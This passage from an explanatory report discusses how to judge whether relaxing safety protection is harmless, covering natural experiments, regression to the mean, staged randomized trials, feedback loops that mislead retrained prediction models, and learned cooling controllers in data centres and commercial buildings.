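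Britain created another opportunity in 2020, when it delayed roadworthiness tests by six months because of the covid-19 pandemic. Whether a vehicle got the extension depended on when its test was due, not on its condition. About 8.3 million vehicles were due for a test within three months, according to Parallel Parliament's *Motor Vehicles (Tests) (Amendment) (Coronavirus) Regulations 2020* (2020). An analyst could compare cars due just before 30 March, when the extension began, with cars due just after. Both groups were on the same roads during the same lockdown.

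The comparison has to be by due date, not by whether the driver delayed the test, because drivers who went ahead with the test may be more careful or drive more. A poll described in UKROEd's *MOT extension data shows cause for concern* (2020) found that only 56% of drivers who could delay had done so, so dividing any difference in accidents between the due-date groups by 0.56 would estimate the effect on the cars whose tests were late. The same analysis would not work for heavy vehicles. DVSA's *Heavy vehicle test exemptions* (2020) explains that most received a three-month extension, while some with evidence of better compliance received twelve months. A simple comparison could therefore make the longer delay look safe because safer operators had received it.

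### Before-and-after comparisons

A plant with no comparison group can compare the same sites before and after a change. This works badly if the sites' recent records prompted the change, because of what statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose 1,000 road junctions are equally dangerous and average two accidents a year each. By chance alone, about 53 of them will have five or more accidents in a given year, or about 286 accidents between them. If the authorities do nothing, those 53 junctions will have about 105 accidents the next year, a fall of 63%. If the authorities install useless warning signs at those junctions, the signs will appear to have prevented about 181 accidents.

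The direction of the error depends on why the protection changed. About 135 of the junctions will have no accidents in the first year, and those same junctions will have about 270 accidents in the second. If the authorities remove protection from them because of their clean records, the removal will appear to have caused the increase even if the protection had no effect. Regression to the mean makes relaxation look safe when it follows a bad year, for instance when a plant's managers reduce servicing because they suspect that frequent servicing has been causing faults. Failures would probably fall the next year whether or not the managers were right. Leaving a random half of the sites unchanged would show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

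Road-safety studies often lack such a group. A Norwegian study of speed cameras, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, found 20% fewer injury accidents after installation. The "before" periods averaged almost four years, which reduces regression to the mean but does not remove it if the roads were chosen because they had many accidents.

Long-term trends can also hide harm. In 2014, New Zealand moved cars made since 2000 from six-monthly to annual inspections. According to the Ministry of Transport's *Cost benefit analysis of changes to vehicle inspection*, the share of injury crashes due to defects fell from 0.9% in the decade before to 0.6% in the decade ending in 2024. This fall does not show that the change was harmless, because cars may have improved for other reasons. The ministry reports that later evaluations linked the change to a statistically significant rise in the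 likelihood of crashes involving vehicle faults. That rise does not prove the decision was wrong, because the government had allowed for some extra crashes when it projected a net benefit of $2.2 to $2.8 billion over 30 years.

Before-and-after evidence also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. In Scoop's *WoF calculations at odds*, New Zealand's Motor Trade Association, an interested party, estimated that less frequent vehicle inspection would probably cause between about 1 and 26 extra deaths a year. According to NZTA's *Land Transport Rule*, the government phased in the new intervals by date of first registration to spread the demand for inspections. Older and newer cars differ in many ways, so comparing these phases isn't a fair test. The government could have learned more by phasing in the change by the last digit of the number plate, because the cars still waiting would have been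 a good comparison group.

New Zealand will relax the rules again in November 2026, when most light vehicles under 14 years old will need inspections every two years instead of annually, as Autofile's *Shake-up for inspection regime* (2026) reports. The Ministry for Regulation's *Interim Regulatory Impact Statement* recommends evaluating the outcomes after five years.

### Testing a relaxation in stages

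A company can relax a safety measure in random order across its eligible sites, moving a few at a time to the weaker protection and comparing them with those still waiting. Both groups go through the same months, so changes in weather or production affect them equally. The airlines' age exploration also proceeded in steps, but not in random order, so the items that ran longest may have been the ones engineers trusted most.

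Suppose the compressor company wants to know whether the 260 machines still on weekly inspection could move to monthly. It has no record of wear, and in its raw data only 2.8% of machines on monthly inspection fail each month. The company moves 26 of the 260, chosen at random, to monthly inspection. On average, 18 of the 26 will be worn and eight sound, so it can expect 5.6 failures in the first month, or 21%, compared with 1.9 under weekly inspection. The company can therefore correct the raw figure without knowing which machines are worn.

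The company should decide in advance when to stop, because managers who want the savings could otherwise dismiss each failure as a special case. For example, it might return the 26 machines to weekly inspection if five or more fail in a month. The chance of stopping in the first month would be about 69%, compared with about 3% if the longer interval made no difference. If the company applied the rule again in the second month and the machines' condition had not changed, the chances of stopping by the end of that month would be about 91% and 7%. Each further check raises the chance of a false alarm, so the plan should also fix the number of checks.

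By the end of the first month, the trial would have caused about four extra failures, compared with about 37 if all 260 machines had been moved at once. Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. If a crack takes two years to grow, six months without a failure is weak evidence that crack inspections can safely be skipped. Signs such as vibration or small leaks can give earlier warning, provided that permanent sensors, rather than inspectors, record them.

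People may also behave differently once they know inspectors will come less often. Johnson and colleagues looked for such an effect near the cutoffs for OSHA's lists, where the chance of an inspection in the same or following year jumped by about 30 percentage points. Among workplaces not selected for a visit, those just above a cutoff had about as many injuries afterwards as those just below. This is only weak evidence about an announced relaxation, because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived.

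### How many years without a disaster

A trial can measure failures that happen every month, but not disasters that happen once in thousands of years of operation. Let p be the chance of a disaster in one unit-year, meaning one machine or site operating for one year. If unit-years are independent, the chance of seeing no disaster in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, the limit of about 3/n used earlier for critical failures, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

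(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show a disaster rate below 1 in 10,000 per unit-year, a company therefore needs about 30,000 unit-years without a disaster under the relaxed protection. With 1,000 machines, that takes 30 years. If one disaster occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 unit-years.

Even this result may be too weak to support the decision. If the old rate was 1 in 100,000, then 30,000 event-free unit-years would still be compatible with a tenfold increase. A trial comparing two groups would need even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 to 2 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 235,000 unit-years in each group.

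Machines in the same plant are also rarely independent. If 30 pumps share one power supply, a year of operation provides one year of evidence about supply failures, not 30. A fleet can therefore accumulate many unit-years while providing little information about the events most likely to destroy several machines together.

### When precursors can stand in for disasters

Precursors are milder events that come before a disaster, such as small leaks before a fire. Because they are more common, a trial can count them. Suppose a plant has 20 leaks a year and 1% of them ignite, so it can expect 0.2 fires a year. If cutting maintenance raises leaks to 30 a year and 1% still ignite, the plant can expect 0.3 fires a year. Counting leaks works here because cutting maintenance causes fires only by causing more leaks.

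If the plant removes gas detectors instead, it may still have 20 leaks, but 5% of them might now ignite because nobody notices them in time. Fires would then increase fivefold. Precursor counts can replace disaster counts only if the relaxation changes neither the later steps from precursor to disaster nor how reliably people record the precursor. A trial too small to count fires cannot confirm the first condition, so it rests on engineering knowledge.

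A Norwegian experiment on car inspections shows that even a reasonable precursor of accidents, in this case a car's technical condition, can mislead. *Motor vehicle inspection and its importance for road safety* describes the experiment, which ran from 1986 to 1990 and randomly assigned cars to annual inspection, a single inspection or none. *Experimental evaluation of effects of periodic motor vehicle inspection on accident rates* reports that the trial followed 204,000 cars, 112,000 of them without inspection. Inspected cars were in better technical condition, but accident rates did not differ between the groups.

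A later study, *Effects on accidents of periodic motor vehicle inspection in Norway*, found that cars with defects had more accidents and that inspections greatly reduced defects, but it too found that inspections had no effect on accidents. Drivers who neglect their cars may also drive less safely, so repairing the cars would remove the defects but not the main cause of the accidents. Someone who predicted the effect of relaxing inspections from defects alone would have overestimated the increase in accidents.

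These results do not rule out a small effect from inspections. If defects cause less than 1% of injury crashes, as in New Zealand, a trial of this size might miss the effect of even perfect inspections. Roadside checks also continued in Norway during the experiment and may have found some of the worst cars. *Effect on accidents of technical inspections of heavy vehicles in Norway*, a non-experimental study of trucks and buses, estimated that abolishing inspections might raise the number of vehicles in injury accidents by 5 to 10%, but the estimate was highly uncertain and not statistically significant.

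### The ethics of withholding protection

OSHA's lottery was easy to justify because the agency and its state partners can inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so most would have gone uninspected anyway. A relaxation trial is harder to justify because it removes protection that people already have. Workers and neighbours bear the added risk, while the company keeps most of the savings.

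A small trial may be better than relaxing protection everywhere based on confounded records, which exposes more people and may mean the company never finds out what harm it has done. A trial is therefore reasonable when engineers disagree about whether a measure is needed, the likely failures are minor and repairable, and the company can quickly restore the protection. The people exposed should know about the trial and have a say in both the trial and the company's procedure for approving the change.

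This argument does not apply to protection against explosions or toxic releases. A trial small enough to be acceptable could not detect a dangerous increase in how often they happen, and the first clear evidence of harm might be an actual disaster. Engineers can instead vary the protection on test rigs and in physical simulations, where a failure injures nobody.

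## What monitoring and retraining show after deployment

A company that does not test a relaxation in a randomized trial will probably install a model, act on its advice and check whether later events match its predictions. This check is unreliable, even though the new records were not used to train the model, because they come from a plant that the model's advice has already changed. Accuracy can fall because the advice worked, or rise because it did harm. If the company then retrains the model on the new records, the model may learn that a warning sign is harmless when crews had prevented harm by responding to it.

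### Harm that makes a model look better

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when a model can do harm without losing accuracy. It calls a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. It calls a model self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

The AUC, which earlier sections used to compare how well models rank cases, is the area under the ROC curve. For every alarm threshold, this curve plots sensitivity, the share of harmed cases that the model flags, against the share of unharmed cases that it flags. A model with an AUC of 0.5 ranks cases no better than chance. Specificity is the share of unharmed cases that the model leaves unflagged. If a model gives only two distinct scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

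The paper's main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because of the side effects, the centre wants to treat fewer patients and decides to keep the therapy for those with the longest expected survival. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example the therapy does nothing for slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the only patients who benefited.

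Invented survival figures for 100 patients of each kind show what happens to the AUC.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| All survivors | 120 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die after losing their treatment, and these deaths make the model look more accurate because it had already ranked those patients as the most likely to die.

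Retraining can make such an error worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they receive no ECMO and die. A model retrained on the new records then predicts 0%. If ECMO technology improved, the hospital would not find out that these patients could now benefit.

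A plant could make the same mistake if it stopped overhauling the machines expected to fail soonest and overhauled only those expected to last longest. If overhauls had been keeping the first group running, those machines would now fail sooner and the model's ranking would become more accurate.

### When falling accuracy is the sign of harm

Companies are more likely to relax protection where the predicted risk is low. For example, a company might protect two groups of 100 units, which have accident risks of 2% and 6% under that protection. A model estimates both risks correctly, and the company withdraws protection from the first group, whose risk then rises to 20%.

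| | All units protected | Protection withdrawn from the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the first group | 2 | 20 |
| Accidents in the second group | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Specificity | 98 of 192 (51%) | 80 of 174 (46%) |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Accidents rise from 8 to 26. The AUC falls well below 0.5 because the group the model ranks as safer is now the more dangerous one. A monitoring team that sees only the AUC might blame drift, a change in equipment or conditions that makes a model outdated. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent records.

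The retrained model would estimate risks of 20% for the first group without protection and 6% for the second group with it. Its AUC on the new records would be 0.65, slightly above the original model's best, so the problem would appear to be solved even though the two estimates describe risk under different conditions. If the company then protected every unit with a predicted risk above 4%, both groups would have protection again and accidents would return to 8. The next retraining would produce the original estimates, and the company would withdraw protection from the first group again. If the company could afford to protect only one group, it would move protection from the second group to the first. Accidents would then rise to 32 if the second group's risk without protection were 30%.

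*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* lists what a change in AUC means in each situation.

| Who receives treatment under the new policy | Treatment under the old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Cases likely to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Cases at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
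| Cases at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The first row covers the radiotherapy example, and the third covers the relaxation above. Each new policy changes the treatment of only one group, so the AUC shows whether that group's outcomes have moved towards or away from the other group's. The paper proves that if protection lowers the risk in both groups, withdrawing it from the lower-risk group always reduces the AUC, however accurate the model was on past records. If a treatment that helps everyone is reserved for cases likely to do well, the AUC never falls. In numerical experiments, the AUC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

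The last row shows why a team must know what people did with the predictions. In another pair of groups, nobody has protection at first, and the risks are 5% and 20%. The company acts on a model's predictions and protects the second group, whose risk falls to 5%. Accidents drop from 25 to 10, but the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.50. A company that abandoned the model because its AUC fell would lose the benefit.

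The table applies only if the model uses a single feature with two possible values, such as fast or slow growth. The old policy must also have treated everyone or nobody, the new one must treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of cases must stay the same. The compressor company at the start does not meet the condition on the old policy, because its engineers had put some machines of each kind on weekly inspection. If it recorded wear and then inspected all the worn machines weekly and all the sound ones monthly, expected failures would fall from 39 to 36 a month and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.68. In the table, a fall in AUC indicates harm if all machines were inspected weekly before and benefit if none were, so the table does not cover this case.

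The definition of harm also ignores what a relaxation saves. Moving the 80 sound compressors from weekly to monthly inspection would count as harmful because it adds 0.8 failures a month, even if the company has good reason to accept them. The paper recommends the table only to work out afterwards whether a model deployed without proper evaluation did harm. Where a company can count accidents in each group, the rise from 2 to 20 is a clearer signal than the AUC.

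### Why stable calibration can be good news for a relaxation

A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual ones, so about 2% of the units with a predicted risk of 2% have accidents. The paper proves that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each kind of case, the treatment either did not change or has no effect. It concludes that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed anyone's outcome.

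That conclusion should be interpreted differently for a relaxation, because a company that withdraws protection usually hopes that outcomes will not change. If the first group's accident rate had stayed at 2%, the model would still have been calibrated, and the company would have saved the cost of the protection without causing any accidents. Calibration is therefore worth monitoring in the relaxed group, but good calibration among units whose protection stayed the same gives no information about the relaxation.

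This sign is reliable only with many units. If the relaxation had doubled the first group's risk to 4%, there would still be almost a one-in-four chance of two or fewer accidents among 100 units. Newer equipment or milder weather could also hide an increase by lowering the risk at the same time.

### How retraining erases a warning sign

In the next example, the model leads people to add protection, and retraining then leads them to remove it. A plant has 1,000 pumps, of which 100 vibrate strongly at the start of each year. Without repairs, 30% of these fail within the year. Repairs cut that to 3%. Crews repair any pump with a predicted risk above 10%, and each year the plant replaces its model with one trained on the latest year's records.

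| Year | Do crews repair vibrating pumps? | Failures among the 100 vibrating pumps | Risk that the next model assigns to strong vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | Yes | 3 | 3% |
| 3 | No | 30 | 30% |

Strong vibration is equally dangerous in all three years. The model trained on year 2 is accurate about year 2, since 3% is the risk for a vibrating pump that crews repair. The error is using that figure to decide whether to repair the pump.

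Training on all the accumulated records only delays the error. The estimated risk for strong vibration would be 16.5% after two years, 12% after three and 9.75% after four, so crews would stop the repairs in year 5. If the repairs were more effective, crews would stop them sooner.

Medical researchers described this loop before hospitals had much experience of it. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh point out that doctors' responses to a model change the outcomes in later data. The more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate, and Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting may not be the best response. In a reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed* (2019), Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues add that updating a successful model makes it even more likely to rate high-risk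 patients as low-risk, because its own warnings have lowered the risk of similar patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for fitting a new model to data that the old model's interventions have altered.

Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. After enough such cases, doctors may stop trusting the model, or its developers may lower its risk estimates.

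### Simulations of the loop

The best-known test is a simulation that Akhil Vaid and colleagues published in 2023. It used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to study models that predict death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers varied how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results for three situations.

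| Situation | Loss |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | 9–39% of specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a new mortality model | 8–15% of specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

The second result means that a model can make records unreliable for uses its developers never considered. If a kidney warning prevents kidney failure, it also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed. Similarly, if worn bearings in a plant cause both vibration and high temperature, repairs prompted by a vibration model could lead a later model to underestimate the danger of high temperature.

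Lower specificity means more false alarms, so these figures do not directly measure how many dangerous cases a retrained model would rate as safe. They also come from simulations, although the admissions were real. Vaid, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, says the findings apply equally outside health care. The mechanism should, because it requires only a prediction, an effective response and retraining on the result. The percentages depend on hospital data and should not be used for a plant.

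*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found that when predictions influence later data, the AUC could be misleading and the false-positive rate was a more reliable guide. Models updated continuously on new data were more vulnerable to this feedback than models refitted on all the data, which agrees with the pump example. A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), warns that updates can amplify a model's errors unless developers take steps to prevent it.

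A model can appear to lose accuracy even without being retrained. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) tested a published hospital model, unchanged, on altered patient records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they changed the record to "treated" with a chosen probability. If that patient had suffered the predicted harm, they erased the harm with a second chosen probability, as if the treatment had worked. The AUC dropped significantly as both probabilities approached 1. In another simulation, when the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, sensitivity was off by about 40% and precision (the share of alarms followed by harm) was off by about 65%.

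### Recording what people did

Someone who looks only at predictions and outcomes cannot tell a false alarm from an accident that a crew prevented. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed remedies need this information. A plant would have to log the prediction the crew saw, the recommended action, the action the crew took and the time of each. Recording why the crew departed from the advice would also reduce hidden confounding in later analyses.

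Balcarcel and colleagues add that such a log helps to interpret a fall in accuracy. If doctors usually follow a model's warnings, the model may appear inaccurate because treatment prevented the outcomes it predicted, but that cannot be the explanation if doctors ignore the warnings.

With a log, developers could leave the affected cases out of the training data. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing outcomes treatment may have altered could reduce the bias. For the pumps, however, this would remove every vibrating pump that crews had repaired. If crews had repaired them all, the new model would have no data on strong vibration.

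The same difficulty affects monitoring. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity*, consider a hospital that checks a model only on untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. This can raise false alarms because most untreated patients have low predicted risks and because the group changes as doctors' trust in the model changes.

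### Modelling what people did

Lenert and colleagues propose including the interventions in the model. For the pumps, a model with a column for repairs would estimate a 3% risk for vibrating pumps with a repair. It would still need the records from year 1 to estimate the risk without a repair. A plant should keep its records from before the model was introduced, even if standard retraining would discard them as out of date. These records become less useful as the plant replaces its equipment, but they may be its only evidence of what happens when nobody responds.

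Sperrin and colleagues object that adding a column for the intervention is not enough without explicit causal reasoning. Ansari and colleagues agree and note that the column often raises the predicted risk, as the medication entry in the PREDICT model did. The alternative is to predict the risk under a stated action with the causal methods described earlier. These methods rely on the same three assumptions before and after deployment.

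Ansari and colleagues instead use a causal estimate to correct the measured accuracy. Let D stand for harm, A for an alarm and C for the change in the overall rate of harm that the model has caused. The accuracy that the model would have had if nobody had responded to it is then

precision = Pr(D | A) − C / Pr(A)

sensitivity = 1 − Pr(D and no A) / (Pr(D) − C).

In a hypothetical plant, a model raises alarms for 100 of 1,000 machines. Ten of those 100 fail, and so do ten of the other 900, so the model seems to have 10% precision and 50% sensitivity. But repairs have increased from 50 to 90 machines since the plant introduced the model, and an analyst estimates that each repair lowers the risk of failure by 50 percentage points on average. By that estimate, the 40 extra repairs prevented 20 failures among the 1,000 machines, so C is −0.02. The corrected precision is 0.10 + 0.02/0.10 = 30%,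 and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 75%.

In simulations, the corrected values were close to the true ones. But the correction depends on the estimated effect of a repair, which hidden confounding can bias. If each repair lowered the risk by only 25 points, the precision would be 20%. The method also covers only a single prediction per case, with a yes-or-no outcome, and it assumes that the model influences people only through its alarms. That last assumption fails for advice to relax protection, because crews also act when there is no alarm. An analyst could treat the advice to relax as the alarm and use the same formulas. In the two-group example, that would recover the first group's original risk of 2%. This would confirm that the model had been accurate about protected units, but the company's mistake was to use that figure for unprotected ones.

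### Keeping some units on the earlier policy

A hospital can withhold a model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues call this a perpetual or recurring trial. They consider it ethically difficult once the model is part of standard care, because patients treated without it may be at greater risk.

When a model recommends less protection, the ethical problem is much smaller. Units left on the earlier policy stay protected, and the company gives up only some of its savings. In the example of the two groups, the company could have kept protection for a random 20 of the 100 units in the first group. It would expect 16 accidents among the 80 relaxed units and 0.4 among the other 20. If bad weather had raised every unit's risk to 20%, the protected units would have had about four accidents, with only about a 7% chance of having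 none or one. Keeping a small protected group therefore helps rule out causes that affect all units equally. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would require far more units.

When a model's warnings lead people to add protection, the earlier policy is more dangerous than the new one. To keep measuring the risk of strong vibration, the plant would have to leave some vibrating pumps unrepaired. If it left ten unrepaired each year, about three would fail, which may be acceptable for cheap pumps with spares but not for pumps that handle toxic liquids.

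Even then, the small group of unrepaired pumps protects later models only if the plant records which pumps crews repaired. If developers pool ten unrepaired pumps with 90 repaired ones and leave the repairs out of the data, the new model will assign strong vibration a risk of 5.7%, below the 10% threshold, and crews would stop repairing vibrating pumps.

### Counting harm instead of accuracy

*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that, without further assumptions, a model's accuracy on past records has no theoretical relation to its usefulness, because those records contain no information about the effect of the intervention. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* recommends that monitoring focus on changes in treatment and outcomes, and finds that American and European regulators'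 guidance on medical AI still concentrates on predictive performance.

Counting outcomes avoids the ambiguity of the AUC, but the count must be separate for the units whose protection changed. If the second group had become safer for other reasons and had no accidents, the plant's total would not have shown six of the 18 accidents that the relaxation caused. Ansari and colleagues also warn that outcomes are a poor measure of a model's accuracy, since they may not improve if doctors ignore the model or have no effective treatment. This matters less for a relaxation, where the main concern is whether accidents have increased, but if they haven't, it could still be because crews never followed the advice. The log of actions would show whether they had. A random comparison like the one described in the previous section remains the best way to separate the effect of the advice from other changes.

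*Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical AI systems, reports that outcomes became available days to months after the predictions, so a hospital that monitored only outcomes would be late to notice a decline in a model's performance. Missing and delayed data were visible immediately, and were more closely associated with worsening calibration than changes in the patient population were. In a plant, relaxing a safety measure can itself cause missing data, because fewer inspections give the model fewer readings.

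To detect slow damage, the plant needs a measurement that changes before anything fails. If crews repaint some steel structures less often, for example, the plant could measure corrosion depth at the same intervals on those structures and on others kept on the earlier schedule. It would have to measure both groups in the same way, and it should restore the earlier schedule if corrosion on the less frequently painted structures passes a limit engineers set beforehand.

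## Learned controllers and advisers in running plants

Some plants already use learned systems to adjust protective measures, most often cooling. Cooling keeps servers and machines from overheating but uses a lot of electricity, so a system rewarded for saving energy will tend to let temperatures run closer to the limit. These systems either advise operators or set the equipment themselves. They learn from operating records, simulators or their own trials, which differ greatly in how much confounding they contain.

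Operators and controllers cool harder on hot days and when machines are heavily loaded, which confounds cooling records. Rooms can still be warmer than usual at these times, so a model that lacks data on weather or load may learn that strong cooling goes with warm rooms.

Chillers, the machines that cool a building's water, give a real example. Plants usually start a second chiller when demand is high, so power use tends to be high when two are running. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, compared hours with similar outdoor conditions. Two chillers used more power than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. A model that ignored the load might recommend shutting down the second chiller on the busiest days, which would waste power and remove spare capacity.

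### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind developed a system that advised data-centre managers on how to set fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. The managers decided whether to follow the advice. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later work criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

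A later version, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), controls the cooling directly in several data centres. The system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and picks the most efficient action that satisfies the safety limits. Its eight safeguards include discarding actions in which it has low confidence, having the local control system check each instruction against its own limits, and letting operators switch back to the old rules at any time. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings. Like the rule against rarely used treatments in sepsis policies, the confidence check limits extrapolation but does not remove confounding.

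Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. Over the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Because the baseline is historical, some of the gain could come from other changes, such as new equipment. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards intervened, whether temperatures ever exceeded a limit, or whether the system deliberately tried unfamiliar actions to learn from them.

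Researchers disagree about whether to call this system reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, while Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe it as similar to their own reinforcement learning algorithm. The label matters little here because any system that predicts the effects of actions from past records can inherit the confounding in those records.

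### Alternating days in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence of savings because they compared two controllers over the same months. They worked with Trane, which supplies building management systems, at a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their system used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which equipment to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

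The system had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 limits on later measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates. It could guarantee the limits on settings, but it had to predict whether an action would break a limit on a measurement. For an upper limit u, it kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction of several neural networks, σ is the spread of their predictions and α sets the degree of caution. From the remaining actions, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. Occasionally it favoured actions on which the networks disagreed, to learn from the result. These experiments took place in occupied buildings. If no action was safe, the plant's existing rule-based controller took over.

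The learned system and the rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months, so nobody could give either one the easier days. The researchers dropped the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned system cut energy use by 9% at the campus and 13% at the other site. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was near full capacity and left fewer operating options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classifies the study as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

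The learned system broke some limits on measurements about as often as the rule-based controller did. That may be acceptable for comfort in a shopping centre, but not for pressure in a reactor. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the researchers revised them with Trane.

They also loosened limits after noticing that the rule-based controller had taken actions the learned system was not allowed to take. This reasoning can fail in the same way as learning from skipped inspections, because the rule-based controller may have taken those actions only in conditions that made them safe. Records alone could not justify such a change, so the involvement of Trane's engineers was important.

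### A model that ignored the settings

At first, the researchers had less than a year of records, all from the rule-based controller. Because its rules were fixed, many settings never changed. A network trained on these records often predicted energy use from the other measurements alone. Its prediction error was low, but it could not help anyone choose between settings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a related gap across the field, where studies rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

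Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the model's response to each setting. They listed a few dozen relationships that cooling experts expected and that past data supported after adjustment for confounders such as load. For each test, they changed only one setting in a real record. For example, they might raise a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit and check whether the predicted energy use changed by the expected amount. The average error over all the tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

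To pass the tests, the team reduced the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and accepted that ordinary prediction error sometimes rose. They preferred measurements they knew were not significant confounders. They probably meant measurements that would not mask a setting's effect, because leaving a real common cause of the setting and the outcome out of the inputs would add bias.

Even then, the model failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy use. The researchers next trained it only on data collected while the learned system was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller. They suspect that the fixed rules had tied the settings so closely to other conditions that the model could not separate the effects of the two. The learned system's choices had varied more, partly by design. The trials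 were too short to show how much each remedy contributed.

A plant could use the same test on a language model that answers operators' questions. Engineers would ask it what happens to temperature or energy use if one setting changes and everything else stays the same, then compare its answers with relationships they have checked. Explaining past data fluently would not be enough for the model to pass.

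### Records of controllers and records of people

The fixed rules made learning difficult, but they also made it possible to rule out hidden confounders. An automatic controller can respond only to its inputs, so a log of all those inputs includes everything that influenced its actions. By contrast, nobody can be sure that a log contains everything a human operator noticed.

In a hypothetical server room, the recorded load is the same for 1,000 hours, but in 200 of those hours a large computing job is about to start and no sensor shows it. With the fans at 80% speed, the air reaching the servers is 22°C when no job is coming and 25°C when one is. At 60% speed, it is 23°C when no job is coming and 28°C when one is.

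| Who sets the fans | Average at 60% speed | Average at 80% speed | Apparent effect of slower fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician who knows about the jobs | 23.0°C (800 hours) | 25.0°C (200 hours) | 2.0°C cooler |
| A controller that responds only to the recorded load | No data | 22.6°C (1,000 hours) | Unknown |
| A controller that chooses between the speeds at random | 24.0°C (about 500 hours) | 22.6°C (about 500 hours) | 1.4°C warmer |

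The technician's log passes a check for overlap because it contains many hours at both speeds, but comparing those hours leads to the wrong conclusion. A system that acted on that conclusion and always ran the fans at 60% would let the air reach 28°C in each of the 200 hours with a job. An analyst cannot use the fixed controller's log to answer the question, and can discover this by counting. Nobody recorded the jobs in any of the three cases, but they confound only the first comparison because only the technician acted on them.

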